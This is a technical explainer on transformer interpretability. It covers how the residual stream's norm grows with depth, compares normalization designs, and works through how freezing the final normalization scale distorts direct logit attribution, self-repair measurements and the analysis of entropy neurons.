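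Outweighing an old component is also slow. At 4.5% norm growth per layer, halving its share takes about 16 layers. The sublayer in the example reduces that share much faster, in a single step.

Trained models do cancel large vectors. For example, late blocks remove massive activations, and the falling norms in some EleutherAI models suggest that cancellation happens there too. Heimersheim and Turner recognized that a model could partly delete old content if its weights were tuned to the typical scale. The difficulty of cancelling may contribute to the norm's growth, but nobody seems to have shown that it does.

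#### Later layers need larger outputs to have an effect

Franke and colleagues start by assuming that layer outputs are unrelated and have length 1. After $L$ layers, the expected squared norm of their sum is $L$, so the next layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite the stream. This larger output lengthens the stream again, so the layer after it needs a still larger one.

The argument explains exponential growth if training makes the norm of every layer's output a fixed proportion of the stream's norm. For example, if each output is at right angles to the stream and 30% as long, each layer turns the stream by about 17° and lengthens it by about 4.4%. The added length is a side effect of turning the stream and has no use in any layer.

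*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* argues that weight decay counteracts this growth by discouraging the large weights that later layers need, so their outputs do not grow in proportion to the stream's norm. This would explain why layers in the second half of some newer models contribute so little to the stream, and why growth is not always exponential. Franke and colleagues observed growing norms in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but this is also compatible with the other explanations.

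#### Growth as a code for depth

Srivastava and Kanan propose that the learned gain encodes the layer's position, and that the growth reflects this code. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gain vectors before the MLPs grow and change direction with depth. In a two-dimensional projection, they trace an arc of about 143° from the first layer to the last. About 1% of the entries produce this rotation. Similar patterns appeared across 16 models with different normalization designs.

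LayerRoPE applies this idea by computing every layer's gain from one shared vector and a few numbers that depend on depth. In a 134-million-parameter model that normalizes both the inputs and outputs of its sublayers, it reduced the loss from 3.072 to 3.025. Varying only the size of the gain with depth gave a loss of 3.035, and varying only its direction gave 3.053.

These results show that a smooth schedule of gains helps training, but not that the norm grows in order to encode depth. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so it can already compute something different without a depth signal. The gains could also rise just because later layers need larger outputs. And LayerRoPE's learned schedule shrinks each block's input, whereas the gains in LLaMA-2 7B increase with depth.

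### Designs that limit the growth

The original transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the stream after every addition. This keeps the variance roughly constant but can make gradients vanish in deep models. Most newer designs limit what the sublayers add to the stream instead of normalizing the stream itself.

Peri-LN normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Module}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)))$$

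This is the sandwich layout from the section on spike tokens, which Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use. Kim and colleagues argue that if each normalized output has about the same variance $\beta_0$, the variance of the stream grows linearly, by about $\beta_0$ per sublayer. The learned gain in the output normalization can weaken this limit by growing with depth. When they fixed the gain at 1, the model still trained better than a pre-norm model, but slightly worse than with a learned gain.

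Layer-norm scaling limits norm growth by multiplying the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, as Franke and colleagues summarize it. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) propose the method in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, where the "curse" is the weak contribution of deep layers. If the outputs shrink in the same proportion and are uncorrelated, layer $l$ adds only $1/l$ to the squared norm instead of 1. Starting from a stream of norm 1, the norm after 40 layers would be about 2.3 instead of 6.4. The effect is smaller in practice because the learned gains largely undo the scaling, as Srivastava and Kanan found.

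#### Training comparisons

Kim and colleagues trained models with 0.4, 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, with five random seeds. Peri-LN's loss was 0.09 to 0.11 lower than pre-norm's at every size, and its average benchmark score was 1.9 to 2.8 percentage points higher. They excluded runs that diverged, most of which were pre-norm, so the comparison understates Peri-LN's advantage.

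Other groups found different results. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, trained three sizes of GPT-2 with settings tuned for pre-norm. Peri-LN was no better than pre-norm at the two larger sizes. At the smallest size, the pre-norm model trained badly, and its loss fell only to 5.43, against 3.12 for Peri-LN. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, tuned the learning rate separately for each method and found that Peri-LN was clearly worse than pre-norm. The table shows one model size from each study, and the best of three seeds in the last. Lower values are better.

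| Study | Measure | Pre-norm | Peri-LN | Layer-norm scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Loss, 3.2B parameters | 3.20 | 3.11 | – |
| Kan and colleagues | Loss, 1.5B parameters | 2.88 | 2.89 | – |
| Srivastava and Kanan | Perplexity on the LAMBADA benchmark, 1.3B parameters | 21.0 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Trochelmann and colleagues | Validation perplexity | 20.24 | 21.37 | 19.83 |

Only methods in the same row are comparable, because the data and measures differ between rows. Tuning does not explain the disagreement, since Srivastava and Kanan also tuned the learning rate for each method and found a large advantage for Peri-LN. The starting weights may matter, because Trochelmann and colleagues' pre-norm baseline uses GPT-2's initialization, which multiplies each sublayer's output weights by $1/\sqrt{2L}$ in a model with $L$ layers. If the sublayer outputs are unrelated, this makes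 the total growth before training independent of depth.

#### Designs that control the norm directly

The norm-agnostic design, described earlier, multiplies each layer's output by the current norm and removes the part parallel to the stream. With $\alpha_l$ for a learned limit on the relative size of layer $l$'s output, and $m_l$ for a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, the growth factor is

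$$g = \sqrt{1 + \alpha_l^2 m_l^2}$$

This is the formula from the start of this section with $c = 0$ and $a = \alpha_l m_l$. The limits start at $\alpha_l = 1/\sqrt{l}$, which gives square-root growth at first.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* compares this design with a standard one in models of 18 to 40 layers with about the same number of parameters. At 18 layers, the residual stream norm was about 120 times smaller with the new design, though this may partly reflect a difference in embedding norm rather than in growth. The new design had a lower training loss at every depth, and the largest gains were in the deepest models. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, rose from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40. But the design also changes the size and direction of the updates, so the smaller norm may not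 be the reason for the improvement.

Two other designs try to keep the scale nearly constant. Franke and colleagues mix a little of each sublayer's output into the stream, then multiply by a constant instead of measuring the new norm. If the stream and the output are unrelated and have length 1, a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on the output and $1 - \alpha$ on the stream has an expected squared norm of $1 - 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2$, so the constant is one over the square root of this. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the norm of the mixture is about 0.906. If the cosine between the stream and the output is actually 0.3, the norm is about 0.935, and multiplying by the constant leaves the stream about 3% too long after one step. They measured far less norm growth than in a standard GPT. They still normalize each sublayer's output exactly, and found training unstable when they removed all normalization.

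Trochelmann and colleagues instead return to post-norm and add a training loss penalty when the stream's variance just before normalization exceeds 1. They also multiply each sublayer's output by $1/(2L)$. Their best perplexity was 19.08, lower than that of every method in the table's last row. The penalty puts no lower limit on the variance, so it doesn't by itself make the scale the same for every token.

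### What theory says about the limits

The loss of a pre-norm model doesn't constrain the overall length of the stream. Multiplying the embeddings and the output weights and biases of every sublayer by 10 makes the stream 10 times as long everywhere, but leaves every normalized input and the logits unchanged, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. This doesn't explain why the stream grows from layer to layer, because the rescaling multiplies its length by the same factor at every layer.

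Kan and colleagues prove a related result by treating training as a control problem, in which depth is time and the sublayers' outputs steer the stream towards a target. The loss depends only on the stream's final state, so it doesn't penalize large outputs. For pre-norm, they show that the best solutions include outputs of arbitrary size.

Weight decay makes the problem well-defined. With it, the average absolute entry of the final stream of a $D$-layer pre-norm model is at most

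$$\frac{(1+C(\lambda))^D}{\sqrt{nd}}\,\|X_0\|_F$$

where $X_0$ is the matrix of embeddings for $n$ tokens and $C$ depends on the strength $\lambda$ of the weight decay. This bound allows exponential growth but does not predict it. It is also probably loose, because normalized inputs and a common limit on the weights would allow only linear growth, as argued above. In their trained GPT-2 XL, the stream stayed below the exponential bound.

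For Peri-LN, the corresponding bound is

$$\frac{\|X_0\|_F}{\sqrt{nd}} + 2D(\gamma_{\max} + \beta_{\max})$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ are the largest gain and bias in the output normalizations. The factor of 2 is there because each layer has two sublayers. The norm can therefore grow at most linearly and the variance at most quadratically. Linear growth is the worst case, in which all outputs point the same way. The linear growth of variance that Kim and colleagues expect is the case of unrelated outputs. The bound is useful only if the gains stay moderate, and nothing in the design guarantees that.

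### Whether growth is a defect

Norm growth can destabilize training. Kan and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 with pre-norm and with Peri-LN, each with and without weight decay, and ran each combination five times for 20,000 steps. One pre-norm run diverged with weight decay and three without it, but no Peri-LN run diverged. Their analysis links the divergence to large activations, which also make the gradients large in pre-norm models.

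Late layers can also have little effect when the stream's norm is large. Kedia and colleagues cite work showing that Llama-2-70B answers questions almost as well after nearly half its layers, all from the later part, are removed, and they attribute this to the growth of the norm. Consistent with this, the total angle through which the layers turn the stream grows about linearly with depth in the norm-agnostic models, whereas it starts to level off in the standard models.

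But a growing norm is not always harmful. LayerRoPE makes the norm grow more than pre-norm does, yet Srivastava and Kanan found that it matched the loss of their 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less compute. At that size, its final variance was 4 times that of pre-norm and 14 times that of layer-norm scaling. It also kept improving in models of up to 512 layers, while Peri-LN and layer-norm scaling got worse beyond 96. In a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, adding LayerRoPE raised the norm from about $10^3$ to about $10^9$ but still lowered validation perplexity from 12.49 to 12.09.

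When Kan and colleagues multiplied every sublayer output by 0.1 in a pre-norm GPT-2 XL, the residual stream norm grew much more slowly with depth and the loss stayed at 2.88.

The norm of the stream therefore seems to matter less than the relative size $a$ of each new output. LayerRoPE enlarges the outputs along with the stream, while the norm-agnostic design keeps the stream's norm small, and in both, later layers can still change the stream's direction. Large norms can still cause numerical problems, especially at low precision, but they don't by themselves prevent a model from using its later layers.

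A frozen scale should also be more accurate for late layers that add little relative to the stream than for late layers in a design that keeps their outputs large. Removing everything a layer has just added to the stream exactly undoes that layer's growth factor, whatever the direction of the output. At a growth factor of 1.045, this lowers the scale by 4.3%. With square-root growth, it lowers the scale by only about 1.2% around layer 40.

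## How large the error is when the scale is frozen

Freezing the normalization scale can cause an error larger than a component's whole effect, even if removing the component changes the scale by only a few percent. When the scale falls, everything left in the stream becomes larger after normalization, which enlarges the whole remaining logit. That logit is often many times larger than the component's own contribution, so a small percentage change in it can exceed the component's effect.

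This calculation is for the final normalization, just before the unembedding. A component's direct effect is the change in the logits after subtracting its output from the final residual stream and recomputing the scale. Direct logit attribution divides by the old scale instead. Neither method includes the component's influence on later sublayers.

### How a removal changes the scale

Let $r$ be the final stream at one token and $c$ the output of one component, both with their average entries subtracted. Write $a = \|c\|/\|r\|$ for the component's relative length, and $\rho$ for the cosine of the angle between $c$ and $r$. If $S$ is the scale before the removal and $S'$ the scale after it, then

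$$\frac{S'}{S} = \frac{\|r-c\|}{\|r\|} = \sqrt{1 - 2a\rho + a^2}$$

After normalization, everything left in the stream is $S/S'$ times its value in the frozen calculation. The table gives this factor for several lengths and directions.

| Relative length of the component | Cosine −0.5 | At right angles to the rest of the stream | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 1.00005 | 1.005 | 1.010 |
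| 10% | 0.949 | 1.005 | 1.048 | 1.111 |
| 30% | 0.848 | 1.048 | 1.125 | 1.429 |
| 60% | 0.714 | 1.250 | 1.147 | 2.500 |

In the third column, the component $c$ is at right angles to the rest of the stream, $r - c$, so the cosine $\rho$ between $c$ and $r$ equals $a$. If $c$ is instead at right angles to the whole stream $r$, the rest of the stream must contain a part that cancels $c$. Removing $c$ leaves that part uncancelled, so the scale rises slightly. In general, removing $c$ lowers the scale only if $\rho > a/2$.

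### From the scale to the logit

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive what this does to a logit. Let $\ell$ be the logit of some token before the removal, leaving out the constant that comes from the normalization's learned bias. Let $d$ be the component's contribution to it at the old scale, which is what direct logit attribution reports. If one changes the component's output so that its contribution changes by $\Delta d$, then

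$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

The first term is the existing logit growing because the divisor has shrunk. The second is the change in the component's own contribution, rescaled in the same way. If one removes the component completely, $\Delta d = -d$. The frozen estimate of the change is also $-d$, so the difference between the true change and the estimate is

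$$\Delta\ell - (-d) = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)(\ell - d)$$

The error is therefore the relative growth of whatever remains, multiplied by the logit that remains.

If a component of norm 10 is removed from a stream of norm 100, and the cosine between them is 0.5, the scale falls by 4.6%, so $S/S'$ is about 1.048. Suppose the logit is 15 and the component contributes 1 of it. With the scale frozen, the estimated drop in the logit is 1. But the remaining 14 grows by 4.8%, or about 0.68, so the logit falls by only about 0.32, and the frozen estimate is about three times the actual drop.

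To measure how much the component favours one token over another, we can subtract the formulas for the two tokens, which gives the same equation with logit differences in place of logits. If the two logits differ by 2 and the component contributes 1 to that difference, the remaining difference of 1 grows by 0.048. The true change is about −0.95, so the frozen estimate of −1 is off by only 5%. The stream, the component and the scale are the same in both calculations, so the size of the error depends as much on the quantity being measured as on the stability of the scale.

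The frozen estimate can also have the wrong sign. If the component in the first example contributed only 0.5 to the logit of 15, the frozen estimate would be a fall of 0.5. But removing the component also reduces the scale by 4.6%, which would increase the remaining 14.5 by 0.70, so the logit would rise by 0.20. Removing a component lowers a positive logit only if the component's share of the logit, $d/\ell$, is larger than the relative fall in the scale. Here the share is only 3.3%.

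A single logit also has an arbitrary zero point. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding direction shifts all the logits at a position equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes $\ell$ and therefore the error. Rushing and Nanda remove this ambiguity by subtracting the average logit at each position, which is unnecessary for logit differences because the shift cancels.

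#### Small components

Freezing the scale gives a small absolute error for a small component, because removing the component barely changes the scale, but the relative error can still be large. If the component in the example is ten times smaller, its norm is 1 and it contributes 0.1 to the logit. Removing it raises the factor $S/S'$ to only 1.005, but this adds 0.074 to the remaining 14.9. The true change in the logit is about −0.026, so the frozen estimate of −0.1 is almost four times too large.

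The relative error persists as a component gets smaller because its contribution and its effect on the scale shrink together. For a very small component, the true change is approximately $-(d - a\rho\,\ell)$, where both terms are proportional to the component's length. *READ* pointed out this problem for parts of the input that only lengthen the stream.

The error depends on the angle between the small component and the rest of the stream. If they are orthogonal, removing the component changes the scale by only 0.005%, and the error is less than 0.001, under 1% of the component's contribution. So a small component is safe to study with a frozen scale if it is nearly orthogonal to the rest of the stream, or if the logit difference being read out is small.

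#### What the error means for probabilities

A change in the scale multiplies all the centred logits at a position by the same factor, apart from the removed component's own contribution. The factor does not change which token is most likely, but it makes the model more confident if it is above 1. If two tokens' logits differ by 10, a factor of 1.048 widens the gap by almost half a logit. The probabilities hardly move, because the more likely token already had more than 99.99% of their combined probability. A large error in logits can thus be a small error in the prediction. The error matters more when several tokens have similar probabilities. Some neurons act mainly through this common factor, as the next section explains.

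### Direct logit attribution against the direct effect

The size of the error in a real model depends on the lengths, angles and logits that occur there. Baroni and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They calculated each attention head's direct effect and direct logit attribution on the logit of the correct next token. The average size of the difference between the two was 49.07% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.92% to 66.10%.

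This is a ratio of two averages, so the estimate for a typical head is not necessarily off by half. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 2 and an error of 0.2, while another has a direct effect of 0.1 and an error of 0.3. Their errors are 10% and 300% of their direct effects, but the ratio of the average error to the average direct effect is 24%. Baroni and colleagues chose this measure because they saw no consistent proportion between the error and the direct effect. One reason is that, in the formula, the error depends on the remaining logit and the component's alignment with the stream, neither of which the direct effect determines.

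In the worked example, the same measure gives an error of about 209% for the single logit and 5% for the logit difference, and the measured 49% lies between them. With a logit of 15 and a contribution of 1, a scale change of only about 2.3% produces a 49% error, so the large average error is compatible with heads that change the final scale very little. This is an inference from the formula, because the published average combines many heads, logits and scales. The formula also predicts a smaller error if the measurement is repeated on the difference between the logits of two likely tokens.

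Baroni and colleagues repeated the measurement on a copy of GPT-2 Small that they had fine-tuned with normalization in place. The error was 57.85%, with an interval from 38.52% to 74.52%, so the two results are hard to tell apart. The error is zero in their fine-tuned models without normalization because those models have no scale to freeze.

#### Patterns and rankings

For some purposes, an estimate only has to get the pattern right. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how GPT-2 Small completes a span of years with a later year. Its main analysis uses the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding. As a check, the paper replaced the outputs of three important neurons with their outputs on other prompts, only along the direct path to the logits, and recorded the change. Both the individual and the summed results were essentially the same as with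 the logit lens, except in magnitude. The paper concludes that concerns about the logit lens are not dire.

That check supports identifying which years a neuron promotes, but not comparing how strongly different components promote them, because the magnitudes differed.

Rankings of components are less reliable than patterns. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* argues that leaving out the final scale does not change the order of the heads at one step. That holds for the scale of the intact run, which is the same for all heads, but removing a head changes the scale by an amount that depends on that head.

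Suppose head A is the component in the worked example, which contributes 1 to a logit of 15 but has a true effect of 0.32. Head B's output has the same length but is at right angles to the rest of the stream. It contributes 0.8, and removing it lowers the logit by about 0.73. Direct logit attribution ranks A above B, but B's true direct effect is more than twice A's. If the heads make the same contributions to a logit difference of 2, their true effects are 0.95 and 0.79, and direct logit attribution ranks them correctly.

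The same paper lists two other sources of error in such scores, which it considers more serious for heads in early layers. Later attention heads can amplify or cancel a head's output, and that output may favour the answer only after later MLPs transform it nonlinearly. Recomputing the final scale corrects neither error.

### Self-repair through the scale

Removing a component from a network often changes the output less than the component's contribution would suggest. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and define it as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the component's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Their "direct effect" is the contribution at the frozen scale, which Baroni and colleagues call direct logit attribution.

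They expected later attention heads and MLPs to cause nearly all of the self-repair. But self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so no later sublayer receives the head's output. Only the final normalization scale can compensate there.

#### What they measured

Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-160M on a million tokens from The Pile and removed one last-layer head in three ways. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zero, mean ablation with its average output, and resample ablation with its output on unrelated text. They then looked at the 2% of tokens, about 20,000, where the head contributed most to the correct logit.

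| Type of ablation | Tokens where the scale fell |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

They attribute the fall to the angle between the head's output and the stream. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components are probably promoting it too, so the head's output points partly along the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and the output that replaces it is unlikely to point in the same direction.

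The formula explains why resample ablation disturbs the scale least. If the replacement is as long as the original output and orthogonal to the rest of the stream, the factor $S/S'$ in the worked example is 1.043 instead of 1.048. If the original output was also orthogonal to the rest of the stream, the replacement restores the stream's full length and the scale does not change, whereas zero ablation still lowers it.

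Removing one last-layer head shortened the stream by around 5%, which multiplies the remaining logits by about 1.05. Rushing and Nanda point out that even a factor of 1.02 matters, because it adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 between two logits, and a head that contributes more than 1 already counts as significant in many of their models. With zero ablation, they also saw the correct token's logit rise on some tokens where the removed head had been promoting it, which is the change of sign in the example above.

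In GPT-2 Small, zero-ablating one last-layer head changed the scale much more than the other two methods did, but for another head, all three had similar effects.

#### How much of self-repair comes from the scale

To separate the sources of self-repair, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the contributions of all later heads and MLPs, then attributed the remaining self-repair to the scale. Across several models, again on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, the self-repair attributed to the scale averaged around 30% in many layers.

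The paper doesn't make entirely clear what the 30% is a share of. It describes the figure as a share of self-repair in the introduction and discussion, but as a share of the head's contribution in the section that reports the result. The two can differ a lot. If a head contributes 1 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.4, the self-repair is 0.6. If 0.3 of that 0.6 comes from the scale, the scale's share is 30% of the contribution but 50% of the self-repair.

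The calculation divided by the head's contribution. Small contributions gave extreme values, so the percentage at each token was limited to between 0 and 100. Rushing and Nanda note that an average of 30% could therefore mean that the scale's effect exceeds the head's whole contribution on about 30% of tokens and is negligible on the others. They treat the figure as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

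The result is at least compatible with the error that Baroni and colleagues found. If the scale offsets 30% of a head's contribution, the true direct effect is the remaining 70%, and the frozen estimate exceeds it by $0.3/0.7$, or about 43%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, tokens and averages, and only one limited the values.

#### Whether to call it an error

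Baroni and colleagues treat the recomputed scale as correct and the frozen scale as an approximation to it. Rushing and Nanda see the change in scale partly as a side effect of ablation, which puts the model into a state that real inputs may never produce and that it did not learn to handle sensibly. To limit this effect, they suggest either freezing the normalization during ablation or avoiding zero ablation.

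Freezing the scale is harder to justify if the only reason is that the new scale is unusual. A 5% fall is smaller than the 11–16% spread in scale across ordinary tokens in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models discussed earlier. If Pythia is similar, the shortened stream has a normal length, although its direction may still be unusual.

A better argument for freezing the scale is that it splits a logit into parts that add up to it, as the first section explained. It is a mistake, though, to report a component's part as the change in the logit that removing the component would cause. For a direct effect, this mistake is easy to avoid, because recomputing the scale takes one subtraction and one norm.

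### Backup heads that do more than rescale

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the freezing control described in the first section to test whether rescaling alone could make heads in GPT-2 Small look like backups. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Three attention heads, the primary name movers, normally supply most of this difference, and eight other heads are known backups.

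The intact model has a logit difference of 2.574, of which the three primary heads contribute 2.519. Removing these heads only lowered the difference to 2.290. The formula shows that a change in the final scale cannot explain this. At the old scale, only $2.574 - 2.519 = 0.055$ would remain, and even if the removal raised $S/S'$ to 1.5, the difference would be 0.08. The rest has to come from components that changed their outputs. The combined contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.567 to 1.680, and that of the remaining heads rose from −0.773 to 0.392.

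This calculation covers only the final normalization. The scales inside the network also change when the primary heads are missing, which can enlarge the inputs of later heads. The freezing control removes this effect too. As an initial check, replaying the recorded scales in an otherwise intact run recovered the original logits to within 0.001.

The method scores each head by how much the effect of ablating it grows once the primary heads are removed. Freezing the scales improved the separation between the eight backups and the other 133 heads because it lowered the growth of the other heads more. Their average growth fell from about zero to −0.030, while the backups' average fell from 0.076 to 0.062, keeping 81% of its value.

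Rescaling had therefore raised the scores of non-backup heads about twice as much as those of backup heads. This made the two groups harder to tell apart, but rescaling did not cause the difference between them. The result comes from one circuit in one small model, but it shows how freezing the scale can reveal which part of a response depends on it.

### Larger removals

#### A whole layer

If we remove the last layer's entire output, the factor $S/S'$ equals the layer's growth factor, as the previous section showed. Suppose the growth factor is 1.045 and the layer contributes 3 to a logit of 15. The remaining 12 grows by 0.54, so the logit falls by 2.46, and the frozen estimate of 3 is 22% too large.

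Removing the last ten layers at the same growth factor gives $S/S' = 1.045^{10} \approx 1.55$. If these layers together contribute 8 to the logit, the frozen estimate is a fall of 8 and the true fall is about 4.1. If they contribute 14, the frozen estimate is 14 and the true fall is about 13.4. The scale changes by the same amount in both cases, but in the second almost none of the logit remains to be enlarged. A frozen scale can therefore work well even for a very large removal if the removed part accounts for nearly all of the quantity being measured.

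This shortcut applies only to the layers directly before the output. A middle layer's output may overlap with what later layers wrote, so its effect on the final scale depends on the angle between them as well as the layer's growth factor.

#### Many components at once

The error from freezing the scale when several components are removed together is not the sum of their individual errors. Suppose ten components are each like the one in the worked example, with norm 10, a cosine of 0.5 with the stream and a contribution of 1 to the logit of 15. Each has a part of length 5 along the stream and a part perpendicular to it. Assume the perpendicular parts are also perpendicular to each other. Removing all ten components leaves a stream of norm about 57, so $S/S'$ is about 1.75.

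| Calculation | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| Frozen estimates, added up | −10 |
| True effects of removing each component alone, added up | −3.2 |
| True effect of removing all ten together | −6.2 |

Neither sum predicts the joint effect of removing all ten components. The frozen estimates leave out the growth of the remainder when the scale is recomputed. The individual true effects count that growth ten times, each time for a remainder that still contains the other nine components. Recomputing the scale gives the exact effect of each single removal, but the sum of those effects can be further from the joint effect than the sum of the frozen estimates.

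For the same reason, the true effects of individual outputs don't add up to the whole logit. Suppose a stream is the sum of 100 outputs of equal length, all at right angles to each other, and each contributes 0.15 to a logit of 15 when the scale is frozen. These contributions add up to 15. But removing any one output lowers the logit by only about 0.075, so the 100 true effects add up to about half the logit.

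*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* freezes the scale in the backward pass for this reason, as the first section described. The paper tested this on finding which words in a text drive a model's answer, using six datasets and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It used two measures. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the words a method ranks highest worsens the prediction, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much keeping only those words worsens it, so lower is better.

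Freezing the scale usually helps, but not in every model. Without freezing, comprehensiveness was worse in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the same in two and better in six, five of which were in Qwen2.5 3B. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.69 with freezing to 0.36 without it. Sufficiency was worse without freezing in 29 of the 30 combinations.

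These measures remove or keep many words at a time, which favours a method that estimates joint effects. They don't show that the frozen scale gives a better estimate of the effect of removing a single word. The paper's treatment of attention also estimates the effect of changing several scores together, and according to the paper, whether that is desirable depends on the causal question. Whether it is desirable to freeze the scale depends on the causal question too.

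#### A late block that cancels a spike

After a late block cancels the spike at a spike token, the final stream there has an ordinary length, but the block's output is many times longer. The output's length relative to the stream can be thousands of percent, while the table above stops at 60%.

Suppose the final stream at a spike token has norm 100, and the cancelling block wrote a vector of norm 2,970, about the size of the spike in LLaMA2-7B, at right angles to the final stream. Removing the block's output brings the spike back and makes the scale about 30 times larger. If the block contributed 1 to a logit of 15, freezing the scale gives an estimate of 14 for the logit after removal, but the true value is about 0.47. All the other logits also shrink towards their average, and the model's prediction at that token becomes close to random.

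The error therefore has the opposite sign from the one in the worked example. Freezing the scale overstates the effect of removing a component that points along the stream, but it misses almost all of the effect of removing a block that cancels a spike.

Direct logit attribution can mislead in a second way here. It divides the spike by the small final scale, so the early block that wrote the spike and the late block that cancelled it can both appear to make huge contributions to a logit, for example +40 and −40. Neither number describes the block's effect on the prediction, because removing only one block would leave the spike, or its negative, in the stream and make the scale enormous. The two blocks' outputs nearly cancel, so if they are treated as a single component, their combined vector is short and the frozen scale is about as accurate as it is for any other component of that length.

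## Neurons that act by changing the scale

Freezing the final scale misses almost the whole effect of some neurons in the last MLP. These neurons write in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they contribute almost nothing to any logit directly. But their output increases the residual stream's norm, which raises the final scale and shrinks all the logits together. This makes the prediction less confident but hardly changes the order of the tokens. Researchers call these neurons entropy neurons or confidence neurons. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over tokens.

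### The final normalization as a temperature

Suppose the stream at some position gives three candidate tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0, so the top token has a probability of 0.867. A neuron then adds an output at right angles to the stream, with 75% of its norm, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The scale rises by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$. The logits become 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and the top probability falls to 0.805. (This leaves out LayerNorm's learned bias.)

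Under direct logit attribution, this neuron contributes exactly zero to every logit. In the error formula of the previous section, $d = 0$, so the whole effect of removing the neuron comes from the change in scale.

Dividing every logit by 1.25 is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1.25, except that the neuron can change the temperature separately at each token. Normalization lets the neuron flatten any prediction by writing along a single direction. Without normalization it could not do this, because its direct contribution always favours the same tokens, and flattening a prediction requires lowering the logits of whichever tokens are currently ahead relative to the others.

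Lower confidence raises the loss slightly when the model is right and reduces it much more when the model is wrong. The table shows the loss in the example for each possible correct token.

| Correct token | Loss without the neuron | Loss with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| First (logit 4) | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Second (logit 2) | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| Third (logit 0) | 4.14 | 3.42 |

As the previous section showed, a neuron's output at right angles to the stream must have a large norm to change the scale much. A neuron changes the scale more if the stream already has a large component in the direction of the neuron's output. For example, if a stream of norm 100 has a component of 60 in that direction, an output of norm 10 raises the scale by 6.3%.

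### Finding the neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these neurons work. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2 models that had unusually large output weights but barely affected the logits. One group suggested that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Another named them entropy neurons, after finding that raising their activations changed the entropy of the output more than raising the activations of other neurons did.

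Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons whose output weights have a large norm but whose effects on the logits have a low variance. Weight decay would shrink large weights that did nothing useful, so a large norm suggests that the neuron matters. To measure the variance, they computed the cosine between the neuron's output weights and each token's unembedding vector, and took the variance of these cosines over the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged.

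The singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream. They drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, so the last dozen directions are effectively a null space, even though a map from 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits could in principle use every direction. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this null space, where a random vector would have only about an eighth of its length.

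Dropout may help create this null space. Of two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially the smallest ten or so. This does not show that entropy neurons need dropout, and Stolfo and colleagues leave open what else determines their strength.

### How much of the effect runs through the scale

To measure the role of the scale, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in loss, both with the final scale recomputed and with it frozen. They call the frozen version the direct effect, but Baroni and colleagues use that name for the recomputed version.

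Six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small were compared with 100 random neurons from the last layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the normalization scale made a substantial difference for the entropy neurons but no significant difference for the random ones. In some cases, the calculation with the scale frozen captured only a small fraction of an entropy neuron's effect.

The result for random neurons is compatible with the 49% error that Baroni and colleagues found for attention heads in the same model, because that error was for single logits and the loss depends only on differences between logits.

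Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in all seven models they examined, which have up to 7 billion parameters. The final normalization accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Treating the scale as constant would therefore miss about four fifths of the effect in the first group and about a third in the second. These shares are approximate because they compare averages of absolute changes, which do not add up to the total if a neuron's influence through the scale and its influence on the logits have opposite signs at some tokens.

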